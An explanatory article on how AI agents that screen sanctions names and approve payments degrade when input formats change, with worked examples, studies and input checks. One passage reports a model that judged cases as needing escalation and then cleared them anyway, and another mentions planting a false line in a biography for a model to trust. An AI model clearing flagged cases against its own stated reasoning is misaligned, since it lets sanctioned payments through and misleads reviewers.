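# Incident response when an AI agent's classifications drift after its inputs change

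## What these agents decide and what counts as an incident

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that takes in information, reaches a decision and acts on it through other software. Organisations use such agents to decide, for example, whether a payee is on a sanctions list, whether a refund may go out, or whether a command may run on the company's server. Each of these decisions is a classification, because the agent puts an input into one of a few categories. If the agent answers "approve", the money moves or the command runs, often without anyone reading the answer first.

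Incident response is the practice of noticing that a system is doing harm, stopping the harm and putting things right. It developed in computer security, where the usual cause is an intruder. With drift, the cause is a change in the form of the inputs. The agent answers as fluently as before, but more of its answers are wrong. Engineers use the word "drift" both for the change in the data and for the damage that follows. Here it means that the agent's classifications get worse over time after its inputs change.

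### Screening names and approving requests

Name screening checks whether the name and address of a person or firm match an entry on a list. Banks do it because the law forbids them to serve anyone under sanctions from an authority such as OFAC, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. The comparison cannot be exact because the same firm can appear under many spellings. In the test data from Allen and Hatfield (2025), *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, "345 E. Railway Avenue" and "345 East Railway Ave." are the same address, but "345 W. Railway Street" is a different one. Conventional "fuzzy matching" programs, which measure how similar two strings are, gave matching and non-matching pairs like these about the same score on average.

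*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes how banks screen customers in stages. A screening program raises an alert when a customer resembles an entry on a sanctions list. A first-level analyst compares names and dates of birth under a written policy, then either clears the alert or escalates it to an investigator. Almost all alerts are false, so the job is tedious and an obvious candidate for automation. Huyut gave it to three language models that a bank can run on its own machines and tested them on 12,200 invented customers. The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to the investigators, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule that checked dates. They also cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed persons who had set off an alert. The rule cleared none once Huyut excluded 21 wrongly constructed test customers, though it had seemed to do no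 better than the models before that correction.

Larger losses came earlier in the chain, at fuzzy matching, which found only 69% of the listed persons whose Arabic-origin names appeared in Turkish spelling. The rest raised no alert on their own list entry, so no human or model analyst could have caught them.

Approving requests is a broader task than screening names. An approval classifier is a model that decides whether a requested action may go ahead, must be held or must go to a person. Some coding products use one to decide which commands may run unattended. Unlike screening, where the right answer is a fact about identity, approval depends on the organisation's own policy, and two careful employees may disagree about the right answer. A payments agent often does both jobs, using the result of the name screen when deciding whether to pay.

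### Misses, false holds and the threshold

Such an agent can make two kinds of error. A miss is when it approves a request it should have held, and the miss rate is the share of such requests that it approves. A false hold is when it holds or refuses a legitimate request, and the false-hold rate is the share of legitimate requests that it holds or refuses. Misses let money reach people under sanctions and can bring penalties from the sanctions authority. False holds take up staff time, delay payments and annoy customers.

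Many systems score each comparison, commonly from 0 to 100, and treat any score at or above a threshold as a match. A higher threshold means fewer false holds and more misses. OFAC's public search tool has a slider for setting the threshold. OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) explains that a setting of 100% returns only exact matches, and lower settings also return near ones. OFAC doesn't recommend a setting, so each organisation has to choose its own.

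Allen and Hatfield saw this trade-off in fuzzy matching when they tried thresholds of 80, 85, 90 and 95. The share of true matches that the programs found fell steeply as the threshold rose. The language models' results hardly changed. Their scores clustered between 0 and 10 for false pairs and between 90 and 100 for true ones, and on average the larger models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method while finding 11% more of the true matches. Such extreme scores are probably a drawback once an agent drifts. If its wrong scores are as extreme as its right ones, a listed firm that scores 5 stays below any sensible threshold, and lowering the threshold, the obvious emergency measure, recovers few of the misses.

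In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), language models matching sanctions records reached an F1 score of up to 99.0% on a test set, against 91.3% for the rule-based matcher previously in use. F1 combines the share of declared matches that are real with the share of real matches that the system finds. Scores like these hold for live traffic only as long as it resembles the test records.

### Three kinds of shift

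Write X for what the agent receives and Y for the right answer. P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) how often each right answer occurs, and P(Y|X) how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. The documentation page DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, from a software library for checking machine-learning data, starts from two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

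P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Three kinds of shift follow, depending on which part differs between training and live use.

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Payees start writing their addresses in a new format, which has no bearing on whether they are under sanctions.
- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. A wave of fraud triples the number of requests that the agent should hold, and each looks like the fraud of earlier months.
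- **Concept drift:** P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. The company lowers its refund limit, so a request that was fine last week now needs a hold.

Label shift and covariate shift affect the miss rate differently. The miss rate is the probability that the agent approves a request it should hold, so it depends only on the agent and on what such requests look like, which is P(X|Y). Pure label shift doesn't change it. An agent that misses 5% of bad requests lets one through when it gets 20 a day and three when it gets 60, so the harm triples even though the agent is no worse. Covariate shift can raise the miss rate itself, even if nobody has changed the agent, the list or the policy. As DataEval also notes, real cases seldom involve only one kind of shift. For example, a new address format may arrive together with a new group of customers, among whom fraud is more or less common.

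### An invented payments agent

The agent in this example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. It screens the payee on each of 4,000 payment requests a day, then approves the payment or holds it for a member of staff. Of these requests, 20 should be held and 3,980 are legitimate. The agent wrongly approves 5% of the 20, or one a day, and wrongly holds 2% of the 3,980, or about 80 a day.

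Then a new address format arrives in half the traffic, as happens in real payment systems. Suppose the 20 bad requests a day split evenly, ten in each format. The agent still misses 5% of those in the old format, an average of half a request a day, but it misses 75% of those in the new format, or 7.5 a day. In total it misses eight of the 20, or 40%. False holds do not change.

| Per day | Before | After |
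|---|---|---|
| Requests that the agent should hold | 20 | 20 |
| Misses | 1 | 8 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 40% |
| False holds | about 80 | about 80 |
| All held requests | about 99 | about 92 |
| Share of all requests classified correctly | 98.0% | 97.8% |

The last row is the most concerning. Misses have risen eightfold, but overall accuracy has fallen by only about 0.2 percentage points because legitimate requests outnumber the others by 199 to one.

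### The response cycle

The usual starting point for planning a response is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 version described incident response as a cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced the cycle with the six functions of NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework. They observe that incidents used to be rare and were usually over within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months, so organizations cannot wait until it ends to draw lessons.

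Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself. Govern, Identify and Protect are the preparation for it, and a category called Improvement covers applying lessons from any stage to all the others. The Coalition for Secure AI is an open project under the standards body OASIS, and its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) sets out AI-specific work for each of them.

| Function | Meaning in Nelson and colleagues | AI work, according to the Coalition for Secure AI |
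|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set strategy and policy | Decide who may put a new model into production |
| Identify | Understand current risks | Keep inventories of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies |
| Protect | Use safeguards | Validate inputs, filter outputs, limit access |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks and compromises | Monitor the system and record what it does |
| Respond | Act on a detected incident | Switch to a safe snapshot, throttle access, remove the cause, inform users |
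| Recover | Restore assets and operations | Rebuild from a trusted baseline and test before full return |
| Improvement (within Identify) | Feed lessons into every function | Update monitoring and playbooks, use incident records in later training |

The Coalition for Secure AI's example table of roles also settles who decides to take a model offline, a question that can waste hours during an incident. The incident commander is accountable for the decision, and an AI or machine-learning engineer is responsible for carrying it out. Legal staff advise, and communications staff are told. At the payments company, the engineer who first suspects the agent therefore does not have to decide alone whether to stop it.

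### Why drift fits the cycle badly

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework lists "model drift", a decline in accuracy or calibration as the data shift, as an incident type and asks organisations to keep a playbook (a prepared set of steps) for it. But all six of its sample playbooks concern attacks: poisoned training data, malicious instructions hidden in prompts, two ways of corrupting an agent's memory, tampering with the labels on documents that a model retrieves, and the abuse of cloud credentials. During triage, responders first confirm that they have a security incident and then assign it to an attack category, none of which includes drift. A team that followed these steps could therefore examine the payments agent and close the case.

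The focus on attackers comes from computer security, the parent discipline. Nelson and colleagues use a statutory definition under which an incident either endangers information or systems "without lawful authority" or violates law or security policy. All seven of their examples begin with an attacker. The payments agent, however, has full authority for everything it does. The second half of the definition might still cover a payment to a sanctioned firm, which breaks the law, but few security teams would read it that way unprompted. More recent guidance can be even narrower. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) counts an event as an AI security incident only if it comes through an attack route specific to AI. NIST has started adapting its Cybersecurity Framework for AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for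 Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* as a preliminary draft in December 2025.

Much of the general advice still applies. In a blog post on incident response for AI, Microsoft keeps the rules that one person must be in command and that containment comes before investigation. But some standard steps, such as disabling a stolen account or blocking a hostile address, don't apply when there is no attacker.

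There is no error message either. The agent returns a well-formed "approve" and the payment system records a success. The count of held requests, the only number staff see every day, falls from about 99 to about 92, but chance alone moves it by about nine in either direction. Microsoft warns that defenders without good monitoring may first hear of an AI incident from customer complaints. Here there may be no complaints, because a sanctioned firm has no reason to call the bank about a payment that went through, as a customer would about one that was wrongly held.

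No one can point to the moment of failure either. Even when the agent is working normally, it misses three or more of the 20 bad requests on about one day in 13, so a few errors prove little. The failure is a higher error rate, which people can detect only across many decisions whose right answers they know.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) has wording that suits this better. It gives misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions, without mentioning an attacker. On this reading, a system malfunctions when it fails to maintain the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. The duty to report is much narrower. It covers only serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and an incident is serious if it leads to harms such as serious damage to health or property or a breach of fundamental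 rights. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft. After this year's amendments, the first high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027.

If the hypothetical agent's provider had documented a miss rate of 5%, the agent would be malfunctioning from the day the new format arrived, whether or not anyone noticed. The exposure window is the time between the first wrong decisions and their containment. If it lasts ten days, the agent approves about 80 payments it should have held, compared with ten in an ordinary ten-day period.

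## How changed inputs make classifications wrong

A payment request passes through several programs before a language model classifies it. One picks out the name and address from the message, another compares them with the sanctions list, and a third puts the results into a prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions. Another program then turns the model's answer into "approve" or "hold". People built and tuned each step on the inputs they had at the time. If the inputs change, any one step can fail while the others keep working, so an agent can start making mistakes even though its model works as well as before.

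### The change in payment addresses

Banks are going through such a change now. Swift, which runs the network they use to exchange payment messages, is moving them to ISO 20022, a standard that gives each piece of information its own labelled field. Swift let banks send payment instructions in either the old format or the new one until November 2025. Its regular bulletin, *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments*, reported 97% adoption after the changeover weekend.

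Addresses have moved more slowly, because an ISO 20022 message can still carry an address as free text. *Structured addresses and ISO 20022* (Ifrim, 2026) shows one Frankfurt address in all the permitted forms.

| Form | What the receiving program gets |
|---|---|
| Unstructured | Three lines of free text: street, number and floor; postcode and town; country |
| Hybrid | Separate fields for postcode, town and country, and one free-text line for the street, number and floor |
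| Fully structured | Separate fields for street, building number, floor, postcode, town and country |

Swift had planned to stop accepting unstructured addresses after 14 November 2026. A later issue of *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments* showed that in April 61.2% of payments still had an unstructured payer address and 62.9% an unstructured payee address. In late August Swift deferred all the payments changes because large parts of the industry could not meet the requirement, and promised an update by December. The Bank of England then postponed its November release for CHAPS, the British system for large payments, as Payment Expert (2026) reported. The European Payments Council dropped its 15 November deadline for euro payments, according to The Paypers' *EPC delays unstructured address end date for SEPA*. Kosmo's *SEPA-Wirbel in Kroatien* adds that the Council will not set a new date before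 about February 2027, and that some Croatian and Austrian banks still planned to enforce the old one.

A company that receives payments data will therefore see a mix of all three forms for months, and the proportions will shift whenever another bank switches. For anyone screening names, this is probably worse than a hard deadline, because with a deadline they could test beforehand and watch the results closely on the day.

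Structured addresses are supposed to cause fewer false alerts. Swift cites industry figures that 5–10% of payments raise an alert and 99% of those alerts are false, and estimates that a reduction of 25–30% could be possible. One of its examples is Qanawat, a media company in Dubai, whose name resembles that of Qanavat, an embargoed city in Iran. If the name and the town are in separate fields, a program can avoid confusing them. The reasoning is sound, but the 25–30% figure is a forecast from the organisation promoting the standard, which doesn't explain how it was calculated. The announcements and press reports on the delay cover deadlines and readiness, and none includes measurements of how the new addresses affected screening accuracy.

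Kelly and Oloo, in *Navigating sanctions compliance through the transition to ISO 20022*, a guide from the consultancy Protiviti, warn that a bank that assesses the transition poorly may let essential information bypass screening. Programs that convert new messages for old systems may cut text off. Match thresholds, and the exception lists that tell a program which matches to ignore, may no longer suit the bank's appetite for risk. Kelly and Oloo wrote before the changeover, so these are potential problems, not observed ones.

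If a bank's alerts fall by a quarter after the switch, the structured fields may have removed false alerts, as promised, or the screening program may have stopped reading a field. The number of alerts alone doesn't show which happened.

### Fields that move, merge or lose their ends

The invented payments agent's trouble could come from missing addresses. Suppose it holds a payment if the payee's name is identical to one on the list, or if the name is similar and the address also matches. The program that fills in the prompt copies the address from the free-text lines. A fully structured address has no free-text lines, so for half the traffic the model receives a name but no address.

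Ten bad requests a day arrive in the new format. On average, 2.5 of them have an identical name, and the agent still holds those. The other 7.5 use a variant spelling. In the old format, the agent caught seven of these by matching the address and missed the other 0.5. The new format has no address, so all 7.5 go through. False holds stay at about 80 a day because they come from innocent customers with identical names, whom the agent holds whatever their address.

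The model applied the rule correctly. The rule requires approval when there is a similar name and no matching address, so a more capable model following the same rule would have approved the same payments.

An old free-text address may say only "Valencia", which is a city in both Spain and Venezuela. With a country field, a bank can write a rule that discards alerts about the Spanish city, as Swift suggests, but somebody has to fill in the country first. Swift's *How AI is powering the ISO 20022 postal data transition* (2025) describes a free tool that predicts the town and country from old addresses and gives confidence scores and alternatives for review. A company that skipped the review would put guesses into a field that later programs treat as correct. If the tool placed a Venezuelan payee in Spain, the rule would discard the alert.

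Converting a message can also cut off the end of its text. Suppose a sanctions list includes an invented firm, Harbour Light Trading and Logistics (Eastern Ports), but not its parent company, Harbour Light Trading and Logistics. If a conversion program keeps only the first 35 characters of the name on a payment to the sanctioned firm, it removes "(Eastern Ports)", and the payment appears to be going to the parent. Kelly and Oloo note that Swift's translation service marks messages when it has cut something from them. The mark helps only if the receiving company acts on it, such as by sending those payments to a person.

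The effect of moving a field depends on the kind of program that reads it. *Heterogeneity in Entity Matching* (2025) trained several matching programs on records with the columns in one order, then shuffled the columns in the test records. Two of the programs, HierMatch and DeepMatcher, performed much worse because they identify fields by position. After the shuffle, they might compare a town with a surname, for example. A model that relied on the column labels and the text itself performed almost as well as before.

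*Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) studies records with unfamiliar sets of fields. In its test data, 82% of the matching pairs had a combination of fields that never occurred in training. A generative matcher, which writes out its answer as a language model does, performed better than a cross-encoder, a model trained to produce a single output for a pair of records. The researchers confirmed that the unfamiliar fields caused the gap by rebalancing the data so that only 17% of the matching pairs had unseen combinations.

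They also found a subtler shift, in which agreement on a field becomes better or worse evidence of a match. This kind of concept drift could easily happen with addresses. If the town field becomes compulsory and busy clerks enter the town of the payee's head office, two firms listed in the same town may be unrelated.

Language models handle such problems better, but only if they still receive the text they need. OpenSanctions, which compiles an open database of sanctioned people and politicians, uses language models to check for duplicate records. Its article *How LLMs are changing screening* describes a pair of records for substitute councillors in two Austrian villages, Schlins and Schruns. A conventional method gave the pair a similarity score of 0.97, a nearly certain match, but the model correctly kept the records apart because it read the description of each post. If an upstream change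 had dropped those descriptions, the model would have lost the information it used to distinguish the records.

### What Allen and Hatfield measured

This tolerance for messy text is the main reason to use a language model for screening. Allen and Hatfield's Federal Reserve test, cited earlier, is the most detailed measurement of it for sanctions data and also shows where the advantage comes from.

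Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each with an identical string, an unrelated one, a harmless variant and a deceptive near-miss, using GPT-4o to help write the last two. They ran the resulting 2,756 comparisons on a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova.

Allen and Hatfield compared these with four common fuzzy-matching methods. Levenshtein counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other. Jaro-Winkler measures shared characters and gives more weight to the beginning. Token sort puts the words in alphabetical order before comparing, and token set compares the words that the strings have in common. A fifth method, the weighted ratio, selects from several such methods based on the lengths of the strings. To make the comparison fairer, Allen and Hatfield cleaned up the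 text with 17 replacement rules for names and 37 for addresses, such as changing "ltd" to "limited".

| Larger language models compared with | Fewer false positives | More true matches found |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the four methods, raw text | 91% | 40% |
| The average of the four methods, cleaned text | Similar | About 17% |
| The weighted ratio, cleaned text | 92% | About 11% |

As the last column shows, more than half of the language models' lead in finding matches disappeared once 54 simple rules had replaced the abbreviations. Their lead in avoiding false alarms remained, presumably because a list of abbreviations can't help a program recognize that East Railway Avenue and West Railway Street are different places. Replacement rules also depend on the input's format, and an abbreviation such as "St." can mean either "Street" or "Saint".

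The larger language models took about 180 seconds on average for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds, so the fuzzy methods are an obvious fallback if the model has to be switched off. To reduce the run time, Allen and Hatfield built a cascade. It accepts exact matches at once, then calculates the weighted ratio for the remaining pairs. It classifies pairs that score below 45 as different and those above 98 as the same, and sends only the rest to a language model. The cascade cut the run time by 45%, to 99 seconds, with virtually the same accuracy. Using only the fastest of the larger models halved the run time again.

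The cascade's thresholds, 45 and 98, were chosen by comparing scores with outcomes in the data. That is sensible for a fixed test, but it makes the cascade depend on the test's format. If a new address layout pushes a true match below 45, the cascade rejects the pair without sending it to a language model. Companies that adopt the cascade for speed therefore reintroduce some of the brittleness they were using a language model to avoid.

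The study did not test how classifications drift when inputs change, because each model judged one fixed set of strings whose format stayed the same. It also left out difficult inputs. It excluded personal names because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations, which the authors considered out of scope. The authors chose ten countries, including France, Ireland and Australia, because they could check the data, and the main languages of all ten use the Latin alphabet. According to the authors, the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, and they expect text cleaning to work less well for these.

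### New spellings and scripts

Spelling varies most in personal names. In Huyut's test, fuzzy matching found every name spelled exactly as on the list, 90.5% of names converted from Cyrillic to Turkish letters, and only 69% of Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling. Adding embeddings, which represent text as numbers so that a program can find similar texts whose letters differ, raised the last two results to 96% and 74%.

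Different spellings of the same Arabic name can get low similarity scores. For example, Abd al-Rahman is spelled Abdurrahman in Turkish. One way to score the pair is to count the characters they share in the same order, double that number and divide by their combined length. With the hyphen replaced by a space, the names have 13 and 11 characters and share nine, so they score 18/24, or 75 out of 100. Adding the surname "Yusuf" to both raises the score to 83, still below the 85 at which Huyut's program, which used a related measure, raised an alert. A bank that opens a branch in Istanbul can therefore miss a large share of its true matches even if its software hasn't changed.

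Language models can recognize Abdurrahman and Abd al-Rahman as the same name, but they have trouble when the script changes. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, the models' remaining errors mostly involved names written in different scripts and small discrepancies, such as a date that is off by one. Only 3.83% of the pairs in that dataset cross from Latin into another script, so a model could get a third of those wrong and lose only 1.3 percentage points of overall accuracy. High average accuracy on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model will be reliable for a bank whose new customers all write in Cyrillic.

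*Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) isolates the effect by asking the same question about the same people and changing only the script of their names. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised 35.1% of the true matches when both names were in Latin letters, but only 8.5% when both were in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. It rejected almost all the false pairs in both scripts. The task was hard because the pairs included pseudonyms and birth names, and larger models would surely do better. The drop is still worrying, because a screening agent that answers "different person" too readily will miss true matches without anyone complaining.

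If an upstream system switches from day-first to month-first dates, an agent that still expects the old format will read 4 March as 3 April. The policy in Huyut's experiment explicitly said that neither a swapped day and month nor a year off by one was a conflict. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash missed 21 listed people, 20 of whom had a small discrepancy of this kind. Gemma-4-31B missed 17, 11 of them because it mistook a variant of the name for a different name.

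Qwen3.8-Flash-Next failed in the oddest way. In 17 of its 24 misses, it assessed the name and date in a way that called for escalation, then cleared the customer anyway. Someone who read only the stated reason would have found nothing wrong. These counts exclude the test customers that were constructed incorrectly. They also suggest that the same input change would harm three agents in different ways, so a company that replaces its model can't assume the new one has the same weaknesses.

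### Thresholds and examples left over from old traffic

In some of these cases the system still has the information it needs, but its threshold is wrong for the new inputs. Suppose a screening program has a threshold of 85, and true matches score between 88 and 97 in the old format. A new format lowers every score by eight points. The true matches now score between 80 and 89, so the program discards about half of them, although it still ranks them above the false ones. Lowering the threshold to 77 would recover them all.

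Huyut explains in a summary of the work on Indian scripts that the models still scored matching pairs well above the others, so much of the gap, though not all, came from a misplaced threshold. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, adding a learned correction to the model's internal state made it find more than five times as many Marathi matches, and much of that gain came from moving the threshold. The rest of the gap came from a reduced ability to tell matching pairs from others, which no threshold can repair.

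Many prompts include a few solved cases to show the model what to do, and these can go stale in a similar way. Suppose the payments agent's prompt shows five pairs of firms, all with one-line addresses, and in the pairs marked "different" one firm has no street name. When hybrid addresses arrive, with separate fields for town and country, many customers leave the street line empty. The model may take the empty line as a sign that the firms are different, because a missing street name went with "different" in its examples.

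These examples may not be worth the risk. Allen and Hatfield found negligible differences in accuracy between prompts with and without them. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, GPT-5.2 Pro had an F1 score of 98.5% without examples, 98.8% with four and 98.6% with eight. Examples did not help a smaller model once the researchers tuned the instructions. Examples also add formatting that can change by accident. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples could move accuracy by 30 percentage points.

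### Requests that read as if someone had agreed

Approvals can go wrong in a way that name screening can't, because an approval often depends on whether somebody has consented. Say the payments company requires the account owner to confirm any first payment to a new payee. Its old request form had a line that either read "Owner confirmation: none" or gave a name and a time. Then somebody rewrites the form to sound friendlier, drops that line, and starts every request with "As confirmed, please pay the following supplier". The agent treats that sentence as the owner's consent and approves the payment, even though nobody has confirmed it.

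Bayes' rule shows why the sentence should not count as evidence. Let C mean that the owner confirmed the payment, and let S mean that the sentence appears.

odds of C after reading S = odds of C before × P(S | C) / P(S | not C)

The form prints the sentence on every request, so both probabilities are 1 and the sentence doesn't change the odds. A person who handles these forms all day would soon notice that they all begin the same way, but the agent usually judges one request at a time, and in a single request the sentence looks informative.

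OpenSanctions worries about a hostile version of this problem, in which someone plants a line in an official biography saying that a minister has never been involved in money laundering, and a model treats it as fact. The person who reworded the form meant no harm and may never have heard of the agent. Tests of prompt formatting don't help much here because they usually change the layout and keep the meaning the same, whereas the new form changes what a reasonable reader would conclude.

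### How steady current models are

Language models were once notorious for being sensitive to prompt layout. In the best-known measurements, by Sclar and colleagues in 2023, formatting changes such as different spacing and capitalization moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Making a model larger did not necessarily make it steadier. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites results for the Llama 2 chat models in which the spread across prompts grew slightly from the 7-billion-parameter version to the 70-billion one. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 was steadier than GPT-3.5 but still affected.

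These models are several generations old, and part of the problem was in the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 different wordings. Under the usual automatic scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on one set ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged whether each answer was right in substance, because the scoring program had failed to recognise good answers.

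Unreadable answers are a measurement artefact in a benchmark, but they are a fault in a payments agent, where a program also has to read the model's answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), based on 140,000 answers from four models, found that accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could read the output, and that some models were much more sensitive to a new format than others. Huyut had to drop one model, GLM-5.3, after a pilot in which only 59.3% of its decisions were readable. His rule was to escalate every unreadable decision to staff, so a model like that would overload them but would not cause unreadable cases to be approved. If the rule were to approve unreadable decisions instead, the agent would approve payments that it had never really judged.

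Average accuracy can also stay steady while many individual answers change, as long as about as many turn right as turn wrong. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the answers and found that the model was consistently right or consistently wrong under all 12 wordings for only 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 52%. Even if the payments company's average accuracy stays steady, the new errors fall on different payments, some of which may be the important ones.

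Recent results for short classification tasks are more reassuring. *Maya a1* (2026) tests what happens when the possible answers appear in a different order. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, changed its decision on 0% to 2.4% of the items in three small sets. A specialised classifier called Laya changed up to 31.7%, although a later version changed at most 2.4%. The sets had between 58 and 106 items, so 2.4% is two items.

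Language models can be inconsistent when checking whether an item is on a list, which is the core task in name screening. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tested seven models with questions as simple as whether "North" is among "North, South, West, East". Overall accuracy was high, but answers still depended on the wording of the question and the order of the list. In one group of question wordings, none worked perfectly for all seven models, and most of those that worked perfectly for any model did so for only one. A prompt that a company has tuned for one model may therefore not suit the model that replaces it.

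*OpenSanctions Pairs* supports the reassuring results about instructions. Automatic prompt tuning raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B by 1.9 points and made almost no difference to the strongest commercial models. But a stronger model is not always safer for screening. With the same untuned prompt, which told models to look for conflicts between two records, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024 missed 0.6% of the true matches, and Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025 missed 8%. The newer model was far better at telling different people apart and had the higher F1 score. However, the researchers found that language models given this prompt tended to treat trivial discrepancies as conflicts, and a change of format produces such discrepancies.

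## Checking inputs before the agent sees them

Several of the changes described above leave traces that a simple program can find, such as an empty address field or a name cut off mid-word. A company can run such a program on every request before the agent receives it. It takes milliseconds, gives the same result each time and doesn't require the correct classification. But it tests only whether a record has the expected form, and a well-formed record can still lead the agent to a wrong classification.

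### Six checks on one record

Suppose someone asks the payments company to pay Modri Žerjav Shipping d.o.o., an invented Slovenian firm at Pristaniška 99, 6000 Koper. ("D.o.o." is the Slovenian counterpart of "Ltd".) The firm is on the sanctions list, and its address arrives in the fully structured form.

When a record fails a check, the checking program can reject the request and tell the sender why, repair the record, quarantine the request, or send it to a person. A quarantined request waits, unprocessed, until someone finds out why records like it are failing. If the request is sent to a person instead, they decide only about that one payment.

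| Check | Passes | Fails | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields and their types | Name, town and country are all there, as text | The country field is missing | Reject; quarantine if many records fail at once |
| Length | The name has 28 characters and the field holds 70 | The name fills the field to the last character | Repair from the original message, or send to a person |
| Characters | All letters are Latin and "Ž" is a single character | "Ž" arrives as "Z" plus a separate accent, or one "a" is Cyrillic | Repair the accent; send the Cyrillic letter to a person |
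| Allowed values | The country code is SI | The country is "Slovenia", or the town is "N/A" | Repair "Slovenia" to SI; reject "N/A" |
| Agreement between fields | Postcode 6000 belongs to Koper | Postcode 6000 appears with Ljubljana | Send to a person |
| Likeness to past inputs | Half of last month's records had this layout | No earlier record had this layout | Quarantine and alert an engineer |

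Repairing a record automatically is safe only if the record can mean just one thing. "Slovenia" can only become SI, but "Valencia" without a country could become ES or VE, so a program could pick the wrong one. The company should keep the original next to the repaired copy, because investigators will need it if the repair is wrong.

Whether to quarantine a faulty record or send it to a person depends on how many records share the fault. Staff who see one odd record tend to fix it by hand. If 500 records with the same fault reach 20 different people, they may not notice the cause. Quarantine puts those records in one queue under one reason, so staff can see the problem from the queue's length. Once an engineer has fixed the fault, the company can run the whole queue through the checks again. Quarantine delays records, though, and some payments can't wait. Euro instant payments have to arrive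 within ten seconds, so quarantining one has the same effect as refusing it.

The payments company has to check the finished prompt as well as the incoming message. A structured address can pass the check on the message, but the program that copies it into the prompt can still lose it. A rule could require, for example, that any address in the message also appear in the prompt.

On the first day of the new format, 2,000 requests would fail that rule. Quarantining them would prevent the 7.5 misses but also hold up about 1,990 legitimate payments. Reviewing all 2,000 by hand at three minutes each would take 100 hours, whereas correcting the copying program and rerunning the queue might take an afternoon.

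### Names cut short and letters that look alike

A check for names that are too long misses names that another program has already shortened. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before the payer authorises a transfer, a check called "verification of payee". The Euro Banking Association, an industry body, points out in *A match made in heaven?* (2025) that the name field holds 140 characters in the rules for the check but 70 in the rules for the transfer. A legal name of 90 characters fits the first field but loses its last 20 characters in the second, and the remaining 70 satisfy a rule that allows up to 70. The table therefore treats a completely full field as suspicious, even though a few genuine names will fit exactly.

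Computers can store "Ž" as one character or as a "Z" followed by a combining accent. The two look the same on screen, but a program that compares them character by character will not match them. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines normal forms, and a company can remove the difference by converting both its requests and its sanctions list to the same form. Some programs also strip accents, which turns "Ž" into "Z" but leaves the Polish "ł" unchanged, because Unicode treats "ł" as a separate letter and not as an accented "l".

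Invisible characters need similar care. If someone copies "Žerjav" from a web page with a zero-width space in the middle, the name no longer matches the one on the list, even though the two look identical. Deleting the zero-width space is safe, but deleting every invisible character would misspell Persian words that contain the zero-width non-joiner.

Different characters can also look alike, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Unicode has a security standard with rules for detecting mixed scripts and three kinds of look-alikes: within one script, across scripts, and whole words in one script that resemble words in another. The last kind is the hardest to catch. The Cyrillic "сора" looks like the Latin "copa", and a program that examines one word at a time finds no mixture, so it has to compare the word's script with the rest of the record. But a rule against all mixtures would hold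 genuine payees, since Japanese text ordinarily combines three scripts. The standard lets software depart from its rules if the makers declare exactly what they changed. Unicode (2026) released another revision for comment this year, so a company should also record which version it uses.

Small differences like these have real consequences. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) concerns SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software firm that sold programs through Apple's App Store. OFAC put the firm on its sanctions list in February 2015. Apple screened its developers the same day, but its tool failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. Apple blamed the difference between upper and lower case. The names also differ by three full stops, so converting both to lower case would not have been enough.

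Apple had two other chances to find the firm. The address in Apple's records matched the published one, and the records included the full name of the firm's majority owner, whom OFAC had also listed. But the owner appeared as an "account administrator", and Apple screened only people in the "developer" field. Apple found the firm two years later, after improving the tool, and paid $466,912 to settle the case. It then reconfigured the tool to handle capitals, spelling variations and national company suffixes, and began reviewing the tool's logic every year.

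Apple used conventional screening software. A language model would very probably have matched the two spellings to the same firm. But if a cheaper program selects which pairs go to the model, as in Allen and Hatfield's cascade, that program still needs clean text.

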